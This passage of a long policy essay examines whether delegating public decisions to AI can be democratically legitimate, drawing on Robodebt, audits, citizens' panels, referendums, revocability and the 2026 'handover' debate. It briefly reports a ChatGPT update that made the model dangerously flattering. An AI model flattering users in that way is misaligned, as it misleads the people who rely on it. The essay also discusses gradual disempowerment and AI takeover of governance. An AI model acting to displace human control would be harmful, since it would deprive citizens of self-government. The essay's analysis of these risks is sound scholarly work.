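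Unlike most Robodebt appellants, the Idaho claimants had access to the formula, lawyers acting for everyone affected, and a court that could rule on the formula rather than on one person's debt. Their case still took about four years. An ordinary appeal is a tested way to correct a mistake in one person's file, provided the claimant learns of the decision in time and gets reasons specific enough to dispute. A collective case, or a regulator that can suspend the model's use, is needed when the mistake is in the model itself.

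The evidence that explanations work is weaker than the evidence for appeals, mainly because few governments have tried to measure the effects of explanations. A good way to test this would be to send detailed reasons to a random half of refused claimants and count how many in each half appealed and won. After the royal commission, Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters were still opaque and that the government still suspended some payments automatically.

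### Registers and audits

A public register gives citizens the most basic information, that a system exists. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, lists Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam among the places that have set up registers. He thinks a register should also disclose what a system is for, what data went into it and what it can do. But he warns that citizens often can't use so much technical information unless charities, journalists and campaigners can work through it for them. The Australian department behind Robodebt didn't hide that the government was matching tax and benefit records, so a register would have helped stop the scheme only if the entry had also mentioned income averaging and somebody had compared that with the statute.

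Registers and published audits also depend on organisations to report on themselves. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and outsiders can't easily check, so the missing audits don't prove that the other 373 broke the law. A government agency with the same discretion could classify its most controversial system as a spreadsheet and keep it off a register.

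Amsterdam offers a more encouraging example, as Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, hoping to avoid the bias of earlier systems. Tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. When the city tried it on real applications in 2023, new biases appeared against Dutch nationals and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, and the city abandoned it.

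Smart Check is close to what Green recommended. The city compared the model with its caseworkers before relying on it, and the politicians responsible were willing to accept a bad result. Welfare recipients on an official advisory council had opposed the project, so the politicians also had critics to answer. However, the city audited itself, and a less scrupulous city could have withheld the results.

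An auditor could have checked Robodebt's software fairly easily. The royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the system as "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying its rules until a person changed them. An auditor who understood how it handled one file would therefore have known how it handled the rest. But the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commissioner's dismay that four oversight bodies, including the ombudsman and the tribunal, had not hindered the scheme. The ombudsman was misled because it relied on the account of the department that ran the scheme. An auditor who can run the software on test cases is much harder to mislead.

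The royal commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a consistent legal framework for them. The independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for such a framework in March 2026 (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). Five months later, Parliament passed the bill allowing automated decisions in the disability insurance scheme.

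### Letting the public write the rules

None of these measures gives citizens a say in setting the rules. The best-documented attempt to do so for an AI model is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Researchers turned the most widely supported principles into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. They then trained one model on each constitution and compared the models.

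Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age, disability and race, but its political leanings were much the same as the other model's. The researchers did not test whether the participants thought the model followed their principles.

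Anthropic later used only one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, in its Claude 3 models, and it was free to use none. Anthropic also chose the question, and the researchers decided how to combine hundreds of overlapping statements into a usable text. OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged how a model should answer contentious requests. The company compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The judgements mostly matched the Model Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and rejected or postponed others. Both exercises were only advisory, which is level 1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues proposed.

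Public advice has more force when a legislature takes it up. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly selected citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The citizens supported requiring platforms to verify their advertisers' identities, and within months parliament passed a law requiring this. Parliament might have done so anyway, but at least an elected body was accountable for the result.

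No citizens' panel seems to have set the threshold of a benefits model or decided how to weigh wrongly refused claims against wrongly paid ones. These questions would suit a panel better than how a chatbot should behave, because they are narrow, an expert can state the consequences in numbers, and the answer is a figure that an engineer can enter without interpreting it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who favours citizens' assemblies on AI, notes that they need competing experts, since a single group of experts could capture them. On a panel on disability benefits, the agency and its supplier shouldn't be the only people explaining what a lower threshold would do.

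### Collecting reports from the people affected

Panels and audits mostly cover questions chosen in advance. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find problems that nobody anticipated. People who think an AI system has harmed them would submit reports, an administrator would combine the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action. Dai, Raji and colleagues regard this as part of democratic control, because consent to being governed has to continue after a system is in use.

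Dai and colleagues take as their model the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves very little, but an unusual number of them gives officials reason to investigate. Analysis of such reports helped to show that the raised risk of heart inflammation from COVID-19 vaccines was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the US database of complaints about banks and lenders, which passes each complaint to the company concerned for a mandatory response. They know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from patterns in the database. In the Australian case, the department likewise did not act on the pattern in the tribunal's rulings, since it treated every defeat as a dispute about one person.

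Suppose the disability model refuses 30,000 people a year, 3,000 of whom have conditions that come and go. If 300 of those 3,000 report a wrong refusal, and 540 of the other 27,000 do, the reporting rates are 10 percent and 2 percent. The model may be misjudging conditions that come and go, or a multiple sclerosis charity may have told its members about the form. To find out, the administrator would need to check a random sample of files from each group. The reports would also miss people who are too ill or discouraged to fill in another form, and the model may treat them worst.

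It matters who collects the reports. Dai and colleagues point out that a system's operator knows the most about it and can change it directly, but may ignore the reports. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but may have little information beyond the reports. For public decisions, an independent office with a legal right to see the files and suspend refusals would avoid both weaknesses.

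Informal reporting by the people affected has sometimes worked. In April 2025 users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT dangerously flattering, and OpenAI reversed it about a week later. A project called FairFare collected ride-hailing drivers' pay records, which helped the drivers to organise and led to legislation. But Dai and colleagues say that public reporting systems of the kind they propose are not yet in mainstream use for AI. Flattery was also easy to publicise, because it affected everybody and was easy to show in screenshots. A pattern of wrongly refused claims would be much harder for any one claimant to see.

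### Which losses have a tested remedy

The best-tested remedies are for mistakes in individual cases. Informed teams with time to discuss a case can improve on an algorithm, and an independent tribunal can cancel an unlawful debt. Testing before use exposed a faulty model in Amsterdam, and litigation forced Idaho to overhaul another, though both depended on someone being able and willing to act on the result. A parliament could reasonably count these measures in favour of delegating a decision to AI if it also reproduced the conditions that made them work.

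The remedy for citizens' lost influence over the rules is still only a proposal. Companies have shown that public input can change a model, but they kept the power to ignore it. No government appears to have tested a panel whose decisions are binding, or a regular parliamentary vote on a model's threshold. Aggregated reporting has worked for vaccines but remains a proposal for automated public decisions. None of the measures tried so far has restored citizens' control over aims after an AI system took over choosing those aims. All of these measures relied on courts, officials or elected politicians who could still overrule the system.

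## Whether voters can authorise the delegation

Even if nothing makes up for what citizens lose when AI takes over a decision, they might choose to accept the loss. Suppose parliament passed a statute letting a model set the level of disability benefit, or 60 percent of voters approved the idea in a referendum. It would seem odd to call the model's power undemocratic when the people had granted it. Whether the vote is enough to make that power democratic depends on what authorisation requires and how long a single authorisation lasts.

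### Why acceptance and good results are not enough

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public acceptance of a system can't replace a vote, because people can believe that someone holds power rightfully when they don't. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because people rarely question an institution they deal with every day, software looks objective, and companies keep its workings secret. After ten years with a benefits model, claimants might accept it mainly because they had forgotten the alternative.

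Good results don't grant authority, as Estlund argued against rule by experts. Stone and Mittelstadt, following Lazar, distinguish who may exercise a power from how they exercise it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how power is exercised. Even illegitimate rulers can do things that somebody ought to do. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, had no right to rule, but it was right to enforce the law against murder.

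### Consent and public reason

Consent could in principle supply the missing entitlement, if it were informed and voluntary. The woman with multiple sclerosis could tick a box on her claim form to let a model decide. But she probably wouldn't know how the model worked, and refusing would mean going without the money, since only one agency pays disability benefit. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so they would more often be subject to systems that fail the test. They conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems. The lack of consent is hardly specific to AI, because the woman never agreed to have human caseworkers decide her claim either.

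Another possibility is public reason, an idea Stone and Mittelstadt take from Rawls. Rawls holds that power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essential parts no reasonable person would reject. Governments should justify those parts by values that citizens share, such as equal political rights, and not by one religion or philosophy. Reuben Binns suggests applying a similar standard to automated decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt object that shared values are too general to settle the details. Two people who believe in equal rights can reasonably disagree about how many dangerous defendants a court should risk releasing to avoid jailing a harmless one.

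The objection is right that public reason gives parliament little help in setting benefits thresholds and error rates, but it doesn't apply to a handover. Whether AI should have lasting authority over society is the kind of constitutional question Rawls had in mind. A reasonable person could reject a handover because she doubted that the AI was wise enough, or because she thought people should govern themselves even if it was. Public reason therefore provides a strong argument against giving up government altogether.

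### What democratic authorisation requires

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. They think power needs justifying because it lets some people decide for others, and that democracy removes this inequality by giving every citizen equal influence. Drawing on Kolodny, they call for free elections, manifestos clear enough to bind the winners, and ways to contest decisions afterwards.

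Stone and Mittelstadt don't expect voters to design software. Parliaments authorise insurance companies to sell policies, set rules on capital and discrimination, and let the companies work out each premium. Stone and Mittelstadt think legislatures and regulators could likewise set limits for automated systems and leave technical decisions to experts. This is practical, but it requires knowing which decisions are technical. The disability model's threshold only looks technical, so parliament would have to choose it, or at least set limits on it.

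A new power also needs its own authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. By the same reasoning, a statute that lets an agency decide disability claims doesn't authorise a supplier to decide what "substantially" means. Even a clause allowing the agency to use computer programs might not authorise this if parliament didn't know which choices the supplier would make.

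No real democracy gives its citizens perfectly equal influence, since some people have more money, time and information than others. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that authorisation confers legitimacy by degrees, and even a flawed parliament can confer some. That seems right, because otherwise no government would have any authority.

If people must be able to contest decisions, one vote isn't enough. Even in a referendum, a 52 percent yes vote on a turnout of 70 percent represents only 36 percent of the electorate. Those voters have also answered one question on one day, approving a system whose later versions nobody has seen and which will make decisions that nobody mentioned in the campaign.

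Parliament can get closer to continuing control by making the authorisation expire. Suppose members are evenly split over the benefits model five years after approving it. Under a permanent statute, the model stays in use because its opponents lack the majority to repeal it, but it would end under a statute that lapses unless parliament renews it. Parliaments often renew laws out of habit, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious debate, but it does require supporters to win another vote.

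The system couldn't replace a vote by inferring that people still approved of the delegation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that voters know how an election will count their preferences, because each person gets one vote. An AI that infers approval from what people write weights their words in ways that are hard to interpret. Citizens couldn't easily check that it had counted them equally, and the system would be judging its own mandate.

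### A majority that votes to stop deciding

Suppose that after a year of honest debate, and under no threat, 60 percent of voters choose to hand government permanently to an AI that nobody can overrule.

The case for respecting voters' decision to delegate is that self-rule includes the right to end it. If voters may not give up the power to decide, they are subject to a limit they didn't choose. If a court struck down a referendum that approved the delegation, judges would be overruling voters for their own good, a kind of guardianship that supporters of democracy object to. Democracies also limit their own future choices in other ways, for example by signing treaties and making central banks independent.

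The case against letting voters authorise the delegation draws on John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that we should normally leave people's choices alone because we value their liberty, but that a man who sells himself into slavery gives up his liberty for good. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Similarly, if we respect a vote because it is an exercise of self-rule, that reason doesn't support a vote to abolish self-rule.

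Mill's argument depends on the man giving up all his later choices, whether or not the master is selfish. A defender of the handover can point to a real difference, since a slave works for his master's benefit and an aligned AI would work for the people, but this doesn't answer Mill's argument. The referendum is also worse than the sale in one respect, because the 60 percent give away the self-rule of the other 40 percent as well as their own, while the man sells only himself. People who lose an ordinary vote can put up with it partly because they may win the next one, but there would be no next vote after this referendum.

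Treaties and central banks are weak precedents for a delegation that voters cannot revoke, because a country can leave most treaties and legislators can usually change a central bank's powers, even if it is difficult.

Newfoundland is a closer precedent. In 1933 it was a self-governing dominion and nearly bankrupt, and its legislature asked Britain to suspend self-government. A commission appointed by the British government ran the country from 1934 to 1949. In a 1948 referendum, a narrow majority of Newfoundlanders voted to join Canada. Elected representatives had lawfully voted for rule by commission, but that didn't make the commission a democratic government.

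The same distinction seems to apply to the imagined referendum. The vote would be democratic and would make the handover less objectionable than a seizure of power. The government that followed still wouldn't be democratic, because citizens could no longer influence it. A constitution might also forbid the handover however large the majority, as Germany's probably does. Mill's objection would lose most of its force if citizens kept the right to end the arrangement and could use it in practice.

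### People who never had a vote

Even a unanimous referendum would leave out people who were too young to vote or not yet born. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

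People live longer now, but the problem remains. In a country with equal numbers of people at every age, where everyone can vote from 18 and dies at 80, half the electorate 31 years after a referendum would be people who had been too young to vote in it or hadn't been born. After 62 years, the AI would still be governing on the authority of a vote in which no living person had taken part.

Madison replied to Jefferson that later generations benefit from much of what earlier ones do, and can fairly be asked to pay for it. He also feared the disorder that would follow if all laws kept expiring, and thought people could assent to an old law simply by not objecting to it. These are good answers, and they explain why a constitution can bind people who never voted for it. But silence counts as assent only if people could have repealed the law. People born under a permanent handover couldn't, so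 their silence wouldn't show that they approved. They might benefit from the handover, as people benefit from a dam their grandparents built, but unlike the dam, they couldn't get rid of it if they stopped wanting it.

### What citizens say they would accept

Researchers have measured perceived legitimacy by asking people to react to imaginary arrangements. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, analysed answers from 572 members of a German-language volunteer panel, surveyed in April 2019. Everyone saw the same annual EU budget. Each was randomly assigned to read that politicians had decided it, that AI had decided it alone, or that AI had suggested it and politicians had passed it.

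Participants gave politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens take part, but they rated AI alone about half a point lower and the mixed arrangement about a quarter of a point lower. They rated the mixed arrangement about the same as politicians on the fairness of the process and on their acceptance of the budget, and AI alone lower than both. They also thought the same budget less likely to achieve its goals if AI alone had decided it than if politicians had. Starke and Lünich had expected participants to rate AI above politicians on results. The experiment is old, the differences were modest, and the panel was not representative of the EU's population, but later work also finds that people prefer AI to advise rather than decide.

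In three British studies, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They were more willing to accept it on less ideologically charged questions. But *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of participants would approve of a model that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest.

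Why people care about having a say is less clear. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money and paid 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for influence over which organisations received it. The more influence an arrangement gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most of them expected other people to choose organisations they liked too, so Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to get the results they preferred. If so, people might give up their say to an AI that reliably delivered those results. But the experiment didn't involve AI, and choosing a charity is a much smaller matter than choosing a government.

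In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people react to the risks of delegation as well as its benefits. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some, officials did the work, and in others AI did routine parts of it and brought clear benefits. A third set added a paragraph about one risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people couldn't effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it made them.

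Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also made them feel that they were losing control. Among those who read the paragraph on dependence, the average score for loss of control was 5.43, compared with 4.14 when officials did the work. The other two risks had similar effects, and each of the three also reduced trust below its level when officials did the work. Roughly two-thirds of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

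Wuttke and colleagues suggest that governments may win trust with early successes and lose it as the public learns more. That is possible, but the experiment lasted a few minutes and didn't follow anyone over time. The comparison was also uneven, because nobody read about the risks of relying on officials, such as backlogs or prejudice. Still, the results suggest that people who approve of a system after hearing only about its benefits may change their minds when they hear about its risks. A government that wanted informed authorisation would have to explain those risks to voters before the vote.

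Researchers can also raise perceived legitimacy without changing who decides. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 181 people faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who explored a display of other participants' experiences, which an AI interviewer had collected, saw the process as more legitimate. This may have been reasonable, since they had learned why others disagreed with them. But a government could use a similar display to make people accept a decision they had no influence on.

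Recent American polls show little support for letting AI decide alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. More would let it assist, with 34 percent accepting help with hiring and 26 percent with parole. It is hard to say how much of that gap reflects the higher stakes of parole. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have mostly studied the stakes separately from the division of work between people and AI.

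People also trust AI less with values than with facts. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American citizens, 47 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23 percent trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven to be more accurate. They may be wrong about scans, but a government probably couldn't win the public over by relying on its model's accuracy.

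On larger delegations, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, in which 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The pollsters asked about the futures that AI companies hope for, so respondents weren't simply rejecting a catastrophe.

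By contrast, Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found that 41 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would support giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions, with 49 percent opposed. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group, sponsored the poll. The question began "If AI continues to improve" and proposed to "take power away from most human lawmakers" (The Washington Times, 2025). That wording may have attracted people who mainly dislike politicians. Even so, 41 percent is a large minority, and a referendum on a handover is less far-fetched than the other polls suggest.

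None of these polls could give an AI the right to rule, even with 80 percent approval. The people who answered had no power to bind anyone, may not have thought about the question before, and gave up nothing by saying yes. A poll can show a government that it lacks public support, and Stone and Mittelstadt think such pressure can lead powerful institutions to change.

A few voters have had the chance to support an AI in an election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* lists attempts to create AI politicians in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan, which attracted more press attention than votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support from one election to the next and received only 516 votes in 2022. These were fringe campaigns with much weaker technology than today's, so a serious proposal might do better.

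## Whether the power can be taken back

Revocability is the practical as well as legal ability to take a delegated power back. Suppose a statute lets a model decide disability claims. Parliament could repeal it in an afternoon, but somebody would have to start on about 400 new claims the next morning. If only the supplier still knows how to assess them, members will probably postpone the repeal, even though nobody disputes their right to pass it. Any attempt to offset a loss of democratic control depends on revocability, because parliament can fix a weak safeguard only if it can still change or end the delegation.

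### Why a legal right may not be enough

People lose skills they don't use. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims a year and each takes a caseworker five hours, which is work for about 300 full-time staff. After automating, the agency keeps 30 of them to handle appeals. Later it decides to return to human decisions. If a newcomer takes a year to train and an experienced caseworker can train two at a time, the agency will have 90 caseworkers after one year and 270 after two. It won't be back at full strength until the third year, and the trainers will decide few claims in the meantime.

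*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that skills can decline even before software replaces anybody, because people and employers invest less in abilities they expect machines to take over. The paper infers this from incentives rather than measuring it, but few students would train as disability assessors once a government had announced that a model would assess claims. An agency could protect itself by having people decide a random tenth of claims, which would keep 30 caseworkers in practice and show whether their decisions still resembled the model's. But agencies cut this kind of expense first, because in a normal year nothing goes wrong without it.

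Switching to another model can be almost as hard as going back to people. The threshold of 60 means something only on the supplier's scale, the staff know only the supplier's software, and ten years of files are in the supplier's format. Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) notes that such lock-in often comes more from coordination, sunk costs and routine than from better technology. One example he gives is railway track width, which Britain settled by law in 1846. He also expects early choices about how to train AI models to leave traces in their successors.

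Railways also show that people can escape lock-in. In 1886, after months of preparation, companies in the American South moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in two days so that northern trains could use it. The companies owned the track and had agreed on the new width. A benefits agency would need similar advantages, such as owning its files and having a contract that requires the supplier to help a successor take over.

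Some systems also make decisions faster than people can review them. If software sets electricity prices every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and a committee that studies twenty a week will see about one percent of them. The committee could look at averages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing complex AI decisions may itself depend on more AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Parliament could still switch off the pricing software, but it might not know when it should.

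### How small delegations add up

Suppose parliament lets the disability model adjust its threshold every month to keep spending within budget. The model targets 97 percent of the budget to leave a safety margin. A year later, because agencies pad their requests, the treasury lets its own model set each agency's budget at whatever the agency spent the year before. Both rules are sensible and pass with little debate.

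Together they shrink the benefit by 3 percent a year. If the agency begins with 70,000 awards a year, and the number of claims and the size of the payments stay the same, it will make about 51,600 awards a year after ten rounds. Disability benefit would then have fallen by about a quarter, even though each model followed its statute, Parliament never voted for the cut, and no minister or engineer proposed it.

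Meanwhile, the housing ministry has begun to offer adapted flats only to people with an award, and hospitals use awards to decide who gets rehabilitation. A new government would have full legal power to return to 70,000 awards, but it might well decide not to. It would have to raise spending by 36 percent at once and find flats and therapists for 18,400 people whom nobody had planned for.

Human officials could have adopted the same two rules, but an agency run by people tends to notice when it is about to lose money and spends what is left before the end of the year. Publishing the number of awards every year could also have revealed the decline. Accumulation goes unnoticed when each office answers for its own model but nobody is responsible for how the models work together.

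### When a government stops needing its people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a much larger version of this process, which they call gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI trying to seize power. They think governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and that the second reason may matter more. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, for example, needs them to obey. If AI systems earned the taxable profits and ran the police, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences.

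They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Elections could continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Taking power back would be difficult even after a clear vote, because people would have to carry out the decision, and few would still work in government or have much to bargain with.

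Kulveit and colleagues doubt that good intentions would prevent this, since companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. They don't expect the state to restrain companies for long either, because companies could use their profits from AI to influence the state. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

The comparison with oil supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. A government that can do without its citizens' taxes finds it easier to ignore them, but it may not do so. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and its police, so we can't infer from its example what a government would do if it didn't need people at all.

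Jedlička mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. In his view, people who lose work or status tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, demanding rules on the use of AI. He thinks that today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may be better placed to organise than earlier ones, and that the outcome will differ between Europe, China and the United States. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are sceptical for another reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they argue that even human-level AI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need officials who can refuse an order.

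Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness, but their resistance could still fail. The loom-breakers lost, and he accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with enough AI surveillance might stop protests before they grew. Jedlička also expects "AI-loyalists" to appear, people whose livelihoods depend on the systems and who would defend them. If they do, a delegation would become harder to revoke as more people came to earn their living from it. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, while the government still needed the people resisting.

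### The dispute over handover

The argument about gradual loss assumes that people would want to keep control if they noticed they were losing it. In late 2026 a public dispute began over whether they should want to. Scott Alexander had defended a handover of control because he thought people might live better under it. Others in the industry seemed to expect one whether or not it was good.

On 22 October, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked that expectation, which he called the "silent consensus", in a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share it because they sense it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, that the views are his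 own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

As evidence against inevitability, Ball argued that if believers in the consensus had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI systems can do, they would have expected far more unemployment than there has been. This is a fair point against confident forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that delegated power can be taken back, because a delegation can arrive slowly and still be hard to undo. Ball also admitted that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

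On 11 November, the writer Ruxandra Teslo objected that handing control to AI would make people the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed, with no clear point at which most of them would consent. An employee of a large AI company had told her that he could see no future for humanity other than rule by AI. It wasn't his preferred outcome, but he thought it was better than everybody dying. His view strengthens her objection, because consent requires a choice, and someone who believes the outcome is already settled has no reason to offer the public one.

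Teslo relies on conversations, and she acknowledges that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society. She found few detailed descriptions of what a handover would involve. The most concrete, in her view, is *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the best-known people in AI safety. A written plan is easier for the public to examine and reject than a shared feeling that something is bound to happen.

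Executives at rival companies then spoke up for human control. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future". He also said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all future control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

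Three days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But she also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

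Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and writing that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a ruler could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks is often desirable and will save lives, though some uses may need to slow down or stop. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praise human control while selling much the same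 products.

Reports differ on who called handover a "terrible idea". Castro attributes the phrase to Altman, speaking at a *New York Times* event in November. *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes Amodei, in Chinese translation, saying almost the same thing about letting AI govern. They may both have said it, since their stated positions on this point hardly differ.

### Whether to believe the denial

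Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and more clearly from statements by other Anthropic leaders. BNN Bloomberg noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, compared the denial with Amodei's public record and found it consistent. The closest he came to finding contrary evidence was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubted that Amodei had written it or that the company had fully approved it.

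Mowshowitz has the stronger case on the public evidence. Someone can want AI to take over in safety-critical cases, much as people trust an aircraft's autopilot, and still want people to govern. The 2024 remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with wanting people to govern, because deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. But Amodei offered it as one possible future, and said that the AI systems' judgements could derive from human values.

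Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes a more serious criticism, which doesn't depend on what Amodei privately believes. He argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that nobody has held a vote on that. He quotes Amodei as saying in September that joint oversight by a group of democratic governments "would be the work of years". Yet Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both forecasts are right, companies and agencies will have some years to become dependent on these systems before anyone with a democratic mandate can restrain them, and by then that may be hard to do without disruption.

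### Whether the line between a task and government holds

Amodei's distinction is close to the difference between choosing an aim and carrying it out, and it works well for one system at a time. A model that decides how much of the health budget goes to cancer is governing people, while a model that designs a cancer drug is not.

It works less well when tasks accumulate. The model that kept disability spending within budget and the model that set the budget were each completing a task, but together they determined how generously the state treats disabled people, which is a question of government. Driving has the same problem on a larger scale. One automated car only takes its passenger home, but if every car in a country drives itself, whoever sets how cautiously the cars drive around pedestrians is making transport policy.

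Anthropic's own work is another example. Amodei wants limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and the company has said it isn't safe for Claude to build the next generation of models without substantial human oversight and understanding. But 凤凰网 points out that by June Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Each change was a task, and no single one turned Claude from a tool into the builder of its successor. Engineers could approve every change and still lose track of how much of the work they understood.

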